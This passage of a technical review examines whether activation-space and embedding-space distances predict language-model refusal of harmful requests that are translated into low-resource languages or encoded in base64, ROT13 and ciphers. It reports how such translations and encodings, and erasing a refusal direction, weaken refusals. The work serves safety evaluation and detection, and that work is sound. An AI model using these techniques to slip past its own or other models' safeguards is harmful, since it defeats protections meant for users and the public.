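The full OMNIGUARD classifier is a small neural network that takes the layer-57 vector as input. Verma and colleagues trained it on 2,800 English examples and their translations and encodings. It reached 86.22% accuracy on the 53 natural languages and 73.06% on the 20 encodings, but its training data included 29 of those languages and 8 of those encodings. It averaged 81.88% on the languages and encodings left out of training.

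The mix of test prompts makes these averages look more impressive than they are. One baseline that flagged almost nothing as harmful scored close to 0% on five of the seven translated benchmarks and close to 50% on the other two. So those five must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, while the other two are about half harmful. A detector that flagged every prompt would average about 86% on this mix. This may also be why the stricter version of AegisGuard, a separate moderation model, scored 83.21% on the encodings, ahead of OMNIGUARD. The two mixed benchmarks better test whether OMNIGUARD can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On these two, with languages and encodings absent from its training, it scored 72.8% and 71.4%, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

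The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. For some languages and encodings, OMNIGUARD's accuracy was fairly high even though Llama barely did better than chance at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. A classifier that flagged most unfamiliar text would produce the same pattern, so the finding doesn't establish that the activations encode harm in text the model can hardly process.

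In another test, Verma and colleagues trained the classifier only on English and gave it requests rewritten as Python code. Accuracy was close to 50%, then rose to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples of the new format. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts evidently differed, but the boundary learned from ordinary English was in the wrong place. The harmful prompts were instructions from AdvBench and the harmless ones came from a collection of online comments, so the classifier might have learned from those few examples to tell instructions from comments rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones.

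OMNIGUARD predicts whether a prompt is harmful. Verma and colleagues didn't compare its output with whether Llama refused the same prompt, so these results don't measure refusal.

### The last token or an average

OMNIGUARD averages the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that using only the last token worked better in all four models they tried, by 1.7 to 3.3 points of F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct). Hua and colleagues also found the last token better than an average over all tokens or over the last five. This is plausible, since the model begins its answer right after the last token.

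Averaging over tokens gives long additions more influence. Suppose a request has 10 tokens with an average vector of (1, 0), and a suffix adds 20 tokens with an average of (0, 1). The average for the whole prompt is (0.33, 0.67), and its cosine distance from a reference prompt at (1, 0) is 0.55. A translation whose average is (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.20. At the last token, the suffixed prompt might be at (0.96, 0.28), a distance of 0.04, while the translation stays at 0.20. Switching from the average to the last token would then reverse which prompt is farther from the reference.

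The last token of the user's text has a different problem, because it varies between prompts. "How do I make bread?" ends in a question mark, and its base64 version ends in an equals sign. The residual stream starts from the token's own vector, so some of the distance between the two prompts may come from the punctuation. This doesn't happen at the end of the whole input, after the chat formatting, because every prompt ends in the same token there. But as explained earlier, that position is also closer to the model's decision to refuse, so it is worth measuring the distance at both positions.

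Reasoning models offer a third position, the token that ends their written reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested it on several Qwen3 models. It improved the detection of harmful prompts by at most half a point in models larger than 1.7 billion parameters and worsened it in smaller ones. It's also questionable for the tester's purpose, because the activation at that point reflects what the model has just written about the request, which can vary from one sample to the next.

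### Which part of the layer, and where zero is

Researchers don't all save the same kind of activation. Hua and colleagues use the hidden state, which is the running total in the residual stream, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues use the output of each layer's feed-forward network before it is added to that total. Neither paper compares the two, but a simple arithmetic example shows that the choice can matter. In the example, the attention term is zero, so the residual stream after the layer is the earlier total plus the feed-forward output.

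| | Earlier total | Feed-forward output | New total | Distance from reference, new total | Distance from reference, feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 1) | – | – |
| Prompt A | (10, 0) | (0, −1) | (10, −1) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Prompt B | (8, 6) | (0, 1) | (8, 7) | 0.19 | 0 |

Prompt B is farther away in the residual stream because it already differed before this layer, while prompt A is farther away in the feed-forward output because this layer processed it differently. If refusal depends on what this layer adds, distance in the residual stream could obscure that effect because it also includes differences from earlier layers.

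Centring can have a similar effect. The activations for the reference prompt and prompt A are nearly parallel because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting a common mean of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which raises the cosine distance from 0.02 to 2. Cosine distance is therefore hard to interpret when all the activations share a large component. The tester can compute the mean from a broad set of ordinary prompts and subtract it from every vector.

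A tester can subtract a separate mean for each prompt family, for example the average of harmless base64 prompts from all base64 prompts. This removes the general shift that base64 causes and makes it easier to see which base64 prompts differ from the rest. But if base64 weakens refusal for all requests, the subtraction removes that effect too. The tester could then compare requests within base64 but not explain why base64 as a whole has a larger refusal drop than, say, French.

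If one coordinate varies a hundred times as much as another, Euclidean distance mostly reflects differences in the first. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives them equal weight, and Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

### Mahalanobis distance with two prototypes

Chrabąszcz and colleagues give the best evidence on the choice of metric. At each layer, MLPM computes one average vector for harmful prompts and one for safe prompts. They call these averages prototypes. It then measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each, using one covariance matrix for both groups. If the groups are equally common, the standard formula for the probability that the prompt is harmful is

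$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{harmful}}^2-d_{\text{safe}}^2)\big)}$$

A prompt at a distance of 2 from the harmful prototype and 3 from the safe one gets a probability of 0.92. (The formula printed in the paper gives the more distant group the higher probability, which is presumably a slip in a sign.) MLPM then combines the layers as

$$\mathrm{MLPM}(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_l w^l P^l(x)\Big)$$

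where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training penalizes large weights $w^l$ in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero, so only some layers count.

The table shows average F1 on eight benchmarks of harmful prompts.

| Metric | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
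| Euclidean | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

In every model, changing the metric helped more than adding layers. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer alone did better than Euclidean distance on several layers.

The results on unfamiliar data were more mixed. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM separately on three datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, the Llama version scored 83.7 after training on other ToxicChat messages, 69.2 after training on WildGuardMix and 62.5 after training on Aegis. It still did better on ToxicChat than the two simpler activation-based detectors with the same training data, but the choice of reference prompts matters a great deal. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to test translated or encoded requests, so the drop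 could be larger for those.

MLPM also did worse on models that had not been instruction-tuned. Its average F1 was 78.3 with the pretrained version of Llama 8B, against 88.3 with the tuned version. The gap was wider on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, at 76.3 against 97.4. Later training seems to make the difference between harmful and harmless easier to find in the activations, which is a reason to expect the evaluated model's activations to hold safety information that a general-purpose external embedding model might lack.

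A tester with only a few hundred reference prompts can still use Mahalanobis distance, with some care. On Llama, MLPM scored 82.7 with 100 training examples and 86.2 with 1,000. Like the tester described earlier, Chrabąszcz and colleagues have to adjust the covariance matrix before they can invert it. Hua and colleagues use a common adjustment called Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

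This adjustment mixes the measured covariance with that of a round cloud with the same average variance. Even a small adjustment can change how prompts rank by distance. In the earlier example, where the cloud has standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, a prompt 6 units out along the wide axis has a distance of 2, and the prompt 1.5 units out along the narrow axis has a distance of 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the distances become 2.05 and 1.81, which reverses their order. The tester should therefore report the adjustment along with the metric.

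### Comparing with harmful and harmless examples

The tester's basic measure uses only the requests that the model refuses. Any unfamiliar prompt is far from them, whether or not the model would refuse it. Hua and colleagues found the reverse problem in JailDAM, a detector that learns only what harmless prompts look like and flags whatever differs. In its original test, 94.9% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. That share fell to 56.9% when they added harmless prompts of kinds it had not seen, such as questions about medical images.

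Their solution is to subtract one distance from another. One version, KCD, scores a prompt $z$ by its distance to its $k$-th nearest harmless example minus its distance to its $k$-th nearest harmful one:

$$s(z)=\lVert z-z^{\text{harmless}}_{(k)}\rVert-\lVert z-z^{\text{harmful}}_{(k)}\rVert$$

They set $k$ to 50. Suppose an encoded request is 9 units from the harmful examples and 11 from the harmless ones, while a plain-English request is 1 unit from the harmful examples and 3 from the harmless ones. Both score 2, although the encoded request is much farther from both sets of examples. The second version, MCD, fits a separate cloud to each dataset and subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmful cloud from the distance to the nearest harmless one.

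Before scoring, a small network compresses each vector from about 4,096 numbers to 256. The network is trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and to keep prompts from the same dataset together. The resulting distance therefore depends on the training labels and datasets as well as on the evaluated model. It also varies from run to run. Over 20 runs, KCD on LLaVA's layer 16 wrongly flagged an average of 10.1% of harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

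The test data were mostly new to the detector. In an earlier version of the paper, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) list three harmless and three harmful sources for training. Only one of these sources reappears in the test, with a type of attack that was left out of training. On this test, MCD reached an AUROC of 98.6% on LLaVA and 98.1% on Qwen2.5-VL. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Although MCD ranked the prompts well, its threshold still wrongly flagged 15.2% of the harmless prompts on LLaVA and 24.2% on Qwen. Both methods also failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation until they had 5 to 10 examples.

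These experiments also come close to comparing internal and external distance. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on vectors from FLAVA, a separate model for images and text, and the best AUROC on the same test was only 61.7%. Their conclusion that detecting attacks requires the target model's internals is too strong, because the FLAVA classifiers lacked MCD's contrastive scoring and learned compression, so the comparison changes the method as well as the vectors. When they added contrastive scoring to JailDAM, which uses external vectors from the CLIP model, its AUROC rose from 78.9% to 91.5%.

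A smaller experiment in the same paper is fairer, because it applies the same distances to both kinds of vector. Fitted only to harmless examples, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.4% in LLaVA's activations and 97.7% in FLAVA's vectors. With distances to the three nearest neighbours, the figures were 96.4% and 88.7%. The internal distance did better both times, but the gap was much larger with nearest neighbours. The harmless prompts all came from a single dataset, which probably made the task easier. The experiment also tested how well the distances detected attacks, not how well they tracked refusal, and neither FLAVA nor CLIP is a multilingual text-embedding model of the kind a tester would choose for translated prompts.

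### Distance along one direction

As noted earlier, whole-space distance mixes the change related to refusal with all the others, such as those in script, length and format. To measure only the first, the tester can project the displacement onto the refusal direction. If $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the centre of the reference set and $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, pointing towards the refused prompts, then

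$$D_r(x)=(\boldsymbol\mu-f(x))\cdot\hat{\mathbf r}$$

This measure is positive when a prompt has moved towards the answered prompts and negative when it has moved the other way. Using the harmfulness direction instead gives the corresponding measure for harm.

In this invented example, the first coordinate gives the position along the refusal direction, the second changes with script, and the third changes with length. The refused English requests are centred on (4, 0, 0) and the answered ones on (−4, 0, 0).

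| Prompt | Activation | Whole-space distance from refused centre | Distance along refusal direction | Squared distance to answered centre minus squared distance to refused centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba version of a refused request | (3.5, 9, 2) | 9.2 | 0.5 | 56 |
| Harmless English twin | (−3, 1, 0) | 7.1 | 7 | −48 |

The Yoruba request is farther from the refused requests than the harmless twin is, measured across the whole activation space. Nearly all of that distance comes from script and length. The request's position along the refusal direction has hardly changed, so if refusal depends on that direction, the model should still refuse it.

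The last column shows that comparing distances to two centres gives much the same answer as measuring along a direction. Script and length add equally to both squared distances, so they cancel. The same happens in MLPM at each layer, because both of its groups share one covariance matrix:

$$d_{\text{safe}}^2-d_{\text{harmful}}^2 = 2\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{safe}})+\text{constant}$$

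The right-hand side depends only on where the activation $h$ lies along the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{safe}})$, which is the difference between the averages, adjusted for how the activations vary. So although MLPM starts from distances in the whole space, each layer's score measures position along one direction. The cancellation isn't exact in MCD, where each dataset has its own covariance, or in KCD, which uses individual neighbours.

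Distance along a direction computed from English prompts can be misleading for an activation far from all of them, because the direction may not mean the same thing there. For example, if the model can't read a cipher, a prompt written in it may land near the refused requests along the refusal direction by accident. The tester should therefore also measure whole-space distance, since a large value is a sign that the directional distance is being used outside the range where anyone has checked it.

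The labels used to find the direction also matter. MLPM and Hua and colleagues' methods learn from prompts labelled by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refused them. In an experiment by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, Mistral 7B on its own gave harmful answers to 78.3% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix's test set. When MLPM read the model's activations and replaced its answer with a refusal whenever it classified the prompt as harmful, the rate fell to 15.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. So for most of the prompts that Mistral wrongly answered, its activations were closer to the harmful examples, and a tester who used MLPM's score to predict refusal would have expected Mistral to refuse them. To predict refusal, the tester should compute the direction from plain-English prompts that the evaluated model itself refused or answered, and keep those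 prompts out of the test.

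## Measuring distance with an external embedding model

External distance uses the same formulas as internal distance, but the tester doesn't need the evaluated model's weights or have to choose a layer or token position. The main choice is the embedder, and different embedding models can give very different distances for the same text.

### Six models and three languages

In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a content filter that the Singapore government now uses. They compared six embedding models for it. For each model, they measured the average cosine similarity between English sentences from RabakBench, a benchmark of Singapore-specific text, and their machine translations in Malay, Chinese and Tamil. They also trained the same small classifier on each model's vectors to separate safe from unsafe text. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 on Singlish (Singapore's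 colloquial English) and Tamil.

| Embedding model | Similarity, Malay | Similarity, Chinese | Similarity, Tamil | F1, Singlish | F1, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.325 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.696 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.645 | 0.661 | 0.351 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.797 | 0.692 | 0.641 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
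| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.849 | 0.759 | 0.739 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.534 | 61.4 | 56.4 |

The average cosine distance between the Tamil translations and the English is about 0.68 in OpenAI's embedding space and 0.26 in Snowflake's. Bad translations can't explain the gap, because all six models received the same texts. All six place Tamil farthest from English. Four place Malay closer than Chinese, while Cohere's embed-v4.0 and Qwen3 place Chinese closer.

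Unlike the U-Score, these averages don't account for how similar unrelated sentences are in each embedding space. Snowflake's 0.739 would be less impressive if unrelated sentences scored nearly as high in its space.

### Why a distant translation can still be easy to classify

OpenAI's model had the lowest similarity between English and Tamil, and the training data contained almost no text wholly in Tamil, yet the model's classifier did best on Tamil. Cohere's embed-v4.0 had nearly the same similarity, but its classifier failed almost completely. Similarity between translations evidently did not predict well which model would make a good filter.

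Three scores, including the one for Tamil, are identical in the rows for Qwen3 and Cohere's older model, possibly because of a copying error. OpenAI's lead depends on the data, since the Qwen3 classifier scored 87.2 on Tan and colleagues' own test set and the OpenAI classifier scored 77.0.

Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's longer vectors, with 3,072 numbers, capture finer distinctions. Length can't be the whole explanation, because embed-v4.0 produces vectors with 1,536 numbers and did far worse on Tamil than models whose vectors have 1,024.

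Distance and separability can differ, as an invented example shows. The first coordinate stands for English, the second for Tamil, and the third for harm.

| Text | Vector | Cosine distance from the harmful English request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful English request | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0 |
| Its harmless English twin | (0.96, 0, −0.28) | 0.16 |
| Tamil version of the harmful request | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | 0.92 |
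| Tamil version of the harmless twin | (0, 0.96, −0.28) | 1.08 |

A classifier that uses only the third coordinate sorts all four texts correctly, and it could learn this from the English pair alone. Cosine distance uses every coordinate, so the harmful request is much closer to its harmless English twin than to its Tamil translation. Conversely, a model that gave every text the same vector would have perfect similarity between translations, but no classifier could use its vectors to separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

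The external distance for Tamil can therefore be large even when the embedding vector encodes the meaning, because the vector may also have a large component for the language. So a classifier trained on external vectors should be tested as a separate predictor of refusal, alongside raw external distance.

### Which training brings translations together

Gong (2026) uses a measure that does take unrelated text into account. Let $D_{\text{intra}}$ be the average cosine distance between different words in the same language, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ the average distance between a word and its translation. Gong defines Semantic Affinity as

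$$SA = \frac{D_{\text{intra}}}{D_{\text{intra}} + D_{\text{inter}}}$$

The score is 0.5 when a word is as far from its translation as from other words in its own language. Gong calls alignment "great" from 0.60 upwards, "good" from 0.50 to 0.60, and a failure below 0.50. "Great" is a generous label for 0.60, where a word is still two thirds as far from its translation as from an unrelated word (rearranging the formula gives $D_{\text{inter}}/D_{\text{intra}} = (1-SA)/SA$).

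Gong tested 13 models on 952 English–Chinese word pairs in four sets. The last column below comes from the rearranged formula.

| Models | Training, in Gong's account | Average SA | Translation distance as a share of distance between different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | Translation pairs | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, Sentence-BERT | Translation pairs or judgements of similar meaning | 0.68 | 0.47 |
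| Models built from large language models | Mainly predicting the next token | 0.55–0.61 | 0.82–0.64 |
| mBERT | Predicting hidden words in many languages | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| XLM-R | Predicting hidden words in many languages | 0.45 | 1.22 |

LaBSE and mBERT share an architecture, so Gong's conclusion that the training objective makes the difference is plausible. Size made little difference among the Qwen3 embedding models, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But next-token prediction doesn't fully explain how these models learned, because they also went through the contrastive training described earlier. The test also used only single words and one language pair, so it provides little evidence about a full request in Yoruba.

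The same two models rank in opposite order in the two studies. On Gong's set of modern concepts, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.644 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 0.490. In the LionGuard comparison, Qwen3 had the slightly higher similarity between English and Chinese. This could be because only Gong accounts for unrelated text, or because one study used words and the other used sentences. Either way, a tester can't choose a model from a single alignment score.

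An all-English reference set creates another problem. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval Through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, mixed English documents with their translations and tested whether embedding models could retrieve both versions of the document relevant to a question. They recorded the rank at which the second of the two appeared, so the ideal score was 2. With Multilingual E5 and a pool of English and Chinese documents, the average was about 53 for English questions and 651 for Chinese ones. Many models ranked unrelated English documents above the relevant document in the question's own language.

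A Chinese prompt could therefore be close to an English reference set partly because the set is in English. Ordinary retrieval scores may not show this. When Hong and colleagues searched a pool in a single language, the same models did much better and the language of the question mattered less.

### Small changes to spelling

People can still read misspelled English, but its tokens can be quite different from those of the correct spelling. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, studied how LASER, a multilingual embedding model, handles such changes. Keyboard typos and social media abbreviations were among those it handled worst. They then trained a new model to give a misspelled sentence the vector that LASER gives the clean version. On their measures, the new model did up to twice as well as LASER on real online text and up to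 11 times as well on artificially altered text. As with translations, training on pairs brought the two forms of a sentence closer together.

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) ran a broader test in *SAGE*, using scientific papers, news articles and US bills, each with a summary. They made three separate surface changes to each document: randomly capitalizing 25% of the characters, deleting every tenth character, and replacing the letters e, i, a and o with digits. They also altered the meaning, for example by shuffling all the words. A good measure should place the surface versions closest to the original, then the summary, then the versions with a different meaning.

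| Measure | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 |
| Voyage-3-large | 0.229 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.070 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 |
| Levenshtein ratio, which counts character edits | 0.333 |

The paper's main text defines this score as the share of documents for which all three orderings hold, but its appendix defines it as the average of three rates, one for each ordering. The appendix's definition seems to fit the figures better, because the Levenshtein ratio scored between 0.331 and 0.335 on all three collections. An average near one third would result if one ordering almost always held and the other two almost never did.

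If so, a score near one third doesn't show that a model handles surface changes badly. The model could place every misspelled version very close to the original and still score only one third because it also places shuffled text too close. The result for text-embedding-3-small is clearer. Its three rates add up to only 0.033, so for at least 96% of the documents, some surface change moved the text at least as far from the original as the summary was. For text-embedding-3-large, the same calculation gives at least 27%. Short prompts may behave differently, since the documents averaged hundreds or thousands of words.

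Distance and separability may also differ here. When Tan and colleagues randomly changed the case, punctuation and spelling of the Singlish texts, the F1 of their classifier on text-embedding-3-large fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. Their changes may have been milder than those in SAGE, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### What a tokenizer does to base64

An embedding model's tokenizer will usually split a base64 string into meaningless fragments. These fragments also depend on where a word falls in the sentence, because base64 encodes bytes in groups of three. The word "bread" alone becomes `YnJlYWQ=`. In "How do I make bread?", the part that contains the word becomes `ZSBicmVhZD8=`, which shares no letters or digits with the first string. An embedding model would have to learn three encodings of every word, one for each starting position in a group.

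Some models lose part of the content before they embed the text. Nishimwe and colleagues note that LASER's standard preprocessing converts text to lower case. Upper- and lower-case letters stand for different values in base64, so the converted string no longer decodes to the original sentence. A LASER vector for a base64 prompt must therefore mostly reflect the prompt's form.

No published study seems to have measured how close embedding models place text in base64 or classical ciphers to the original plain text. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It compared sensitive words with versions disguised by nine methods of encryption or hashing. In a sentence encoder's embeddings, words were not detectably more similar to their own disguised forms than to those of other words. But the study used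 isolated words, and most of its methods were designed to hide them completely. Anyone who knows the scheme can decode base64, so an embedding model could in principle place base64 text closer to its original.

The tester can check this by computing the U-Score in the embedding model's space for a few hundred harmless sentences and their base64 versions. If the score is close to 0, external distance can show that a prompt is in base64 but not what the user is asking for.

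### Putting both distances on one scale

Since raw distances from the two spaces can't be compared directly, the tester needs to put them on a common scale. One way is to collect a calibration pool $C$, half of it plain-English paraphrases of requests in the reference set and half unrelated harmless sentences. The tester measures the distance $D_s$ from each member to the reference set in each space $s$. A prompt's percentile is then the share of the pool that is at least as close as the prompt:

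$$P_s(x) = 100 \times \frac{\#\{c \in C : D_s(c) \le D_s(x)\}}{|C|}$$

If a space separates paraphrases from unrelated sentences perfectly, the paraphrases fill the lower half of the scale and the unrelated sentences fill the upper half. If the two groups overlap heavily, the space is a poor measure of distance even for plain English.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool has five paraphrases and five unrelated sentences:

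| | Paraphrases | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| External distance | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 |
| Internal distance | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 |

The tester then places four versions of one test request on this scale:

| Version | External distance | External percentile | Internal distance | Internal percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
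| Plain English | 0.30 | 50 | 0.08 | 50 |
| Yoruba | 0.34 | 50 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Base64 | 0.74 | 90 | 0.10 | 50 |
| ROT13 | 0.85 | 100 | 0.35 | 100 |

The Yoruba version's raw distance is larger in the external space (0.34) than in the internal space (0.20). But it is closer than all five unrelated sentences in the external space, while three of the five are closer than it is in the internal space. The percentiles of 50 and 80 reflect this difference. Yoruba and base64 are also a discordant pair, because base64 is farther away in the external space and Yoruba is farther away in the internal space.

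The table includes the plain-English version as a baseline because the test request isn't in the reference set. Even unaltered, the request will usually be farther from the set than a paraphrase of one of the set's members. The relevant measure is how much each alteration changes the distance from that baseline, which for Yoruba is 0 points externally and 30 internally.

A pool of ten can only give steps of 10 points, so a real one should contain several hundred texts. Even then, any prompt farther away than the whole pool gets a percentile of 100. Two ciphers could tie there even if one were much farther away than the other. A second scale avoids this by setting the median paraphrase to 0 and the median unrelated sentence to 1:

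$$A_s(x) = \frac{D_s(x) - m_{\text{paraphrase}}}{m_{\text{unrelated}} - m_{\text{paraphrase}}}$$

ROT13 scores $(0.85-0.12)/(0.66-0.12) \approx 1.35$ externally and $(0.35-0.04)/(0.18-0.04) \approx 2.21$ internally. Neither scale reverses the order of two prompts within a space, although percentiles can create ties. The tester should therefore use the raw distances to find out which distance's ranking of prompts is closer to their ranking by refusal.

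For translated prompts, a second pool of unrelated harmless sentences in the same language helps detect the bias towards English that Hong and colleagues found. If harmless Chinese sentences are as close to the reference set as Chinese translations of refused requests are, the distance mostly reflects the language. The same check works for base64 and ciphers.

### Using at least two embedding models

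The tester should use at least two embedding models trained in different ways. LaBSE and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large are a reasonable pair. LaBSE learned from translation pairs and had the best alignment in Gong's test, while text-embedding-3-large led the LionGuard comparison and had the highest overall score among the five embedding models in SAGE. OpenAI could change or withdraw its model, so a tester who needs others to be able to repeat the measurements may prefer an open one such as BGE-M3. It's also best to avoid an embedding model built from the evaluated model or a close relative. For example, Qwen3 Embedding would be a poor choice for testing a Qwen3 chat model because its vectors might share some of the chat model's weaknesses.

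To check whether two embedding models agree, the tester can compare how they order every pair of prompts. If they order $S$ pairs the same way and $O$ pairs in opposite ways, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Ten Tamil prompts form 45 pairs, so if the models order 36 pairs the same way and 9 in opposite orders, $\tau = (36 - 9)/45 = 0.6$. The tester should calculate $\tau$ within each prompt family. Across all prompts, it could be high because both models place base64 farther away than French, even if they disagree completely about which base64 prompts are closest.

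If tau is low for a prompt family, the tester should report the comparison with refusal separately for each embedding model, because averaging the two models' distances would hide their disagreement. The tester can also repeat the analysis using only the discordant pairs that both embedding models order the same way, since the result for the other pairs depends on which embedding model the tester picked.

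## Low-resource languages, transliteration and mixed-language prompts

A faithful translation keeps a request's meaning, so an ideal embedding model would place it close to the English original, and external distance would predict no drop in refusals. Yet models often refuse translated requests less, by amounts that vary widely. Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and gave them to three models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4%, 1.4%, 7.9% and 56.6% in the same languages. The study counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of these answers may be confused rather than harmful.

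### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues' main finding, that a refusal direction computed from English prompts also works in other languages, holds for directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts too. Erasing any one of these raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in the other languages that the models normally refuse in. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma answered almost no harmful requests in most languages, although its compliance in Yoruba only fell from 58% to 28%.

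This is good evidence that the models use much the same refusal mechanism across well-covered languages, but it doesn't show that a translation's activations are close to those of the English original. If a change of language moves harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount, subtracting one average from the other cancels the shift, so the refusal direction stays the same even as the distance to an English reference set grows.

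Among prompts in the same language, refusal also depends on where a prompt's activation lies. For six languages, Wang and colleagues took the average activation of the harmful prompts that a model had answered and subtracted the average of those it had refused. When they removed this difference from the activations of the answered prompts, the model refused at least 75% of them. When they added it to those of the refused prompts, the model answered between 20% and 100%, depending on the model and language. Some of the averages come from few prompts. Llama, for example, answered only about 20 of the 572 in German. Still, changing the activations changed the refusals, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. An internal distance that captures this difference should predict refusal better than one that mostly captures the language.

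### Separation is not distance

To explain why refusal fails in some languages when the direction is shared, Wang and colleagues point to how poorly the models separate harmful from harmless prompts. In English the two groups form distinct clusters. In many other languages they are closer together, and the harmful prompts that the model answers lie between them. The silhouette score puts a number on this. If a prompt's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the other group, its score is

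$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average over all prompts is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones.

Silhouette measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, not how far they are from the reference set. Suppose two harmful prompts sit at 3 and 5 on a line and two harmless ones at −3 and −5. The average silhouette is 0.75. If a change of language moves all four prompts 20 units sideways, the silhouette is still 0.75, but each harmful prompt is now 20 units from its English version. If only the harmless prompts move, to 3 and 5, the silhouette falls below zero even though the harmful prompts haven't moved.

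Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik to the same set of prompts and tested Qwen2.5 14B. Her results look like strong support for the separation account:

| Language | Silhouette | Rank by separation | Compliance | Rank by refusal | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 1 | 4.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 2 | 24.7% | 2 | 0 |
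| Yoruba | 0.085 | 3 | 61.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 4 | 92.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 5 | 87.9% | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ languages with rank differences $d_i$ is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24} = 0.9$$

The model refuses more in languages with better separation (the correlation between silhouette and compliance is −0.9). But five of the 120 possible orderings of five languages would give a correlation of −0.9 or lower, so chance alone would produce one about 4% of the time. The languages also differ in how much training text they have and how well Google translates into them, and either difference could affect both silhouette and compliance.

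The pattern is much weaker in the earlier data. For English, German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese, Wang and colleagues' silhouettes and compliance rates give rank correlations of 1.0 on Gemma, 0.3 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.1 on Llama. Yoruba accounts for most of the mismatch on Qwen and Llama, where it has the second-best separation of the five languages but by far the highest compliance. Adding Japanese, Korean and Russian gives correlations of 0.81 on Gemma and 0.23 on Qwen. Comparing model sizes doesn't support the pattern either. Yoruba's silhouette was 0.288 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.085 in Ivanova's 14B model, but the larger model complied less despite its worse separation. Overall, silhouette is an unreliable guide to refusal across languages.

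### An external measurement on the same prompts

Wang and colleagues' appendix includes a measure close to an external embedding distance. To check their translations, they translated the harmful prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using SBERT, a sentence-embedding model. Average similarity ranged from 91.4 out of 100 for Dutch to 72.4 for Yoruba. They didn't compare these scores with refusal, but their published figures allow the comparison. Across the 11 languages with scores, higher similarity goes with lower compliance, with rank correlations of 0.84 on Llama, 0.68 on Qwen and 0.88 on Gemma.

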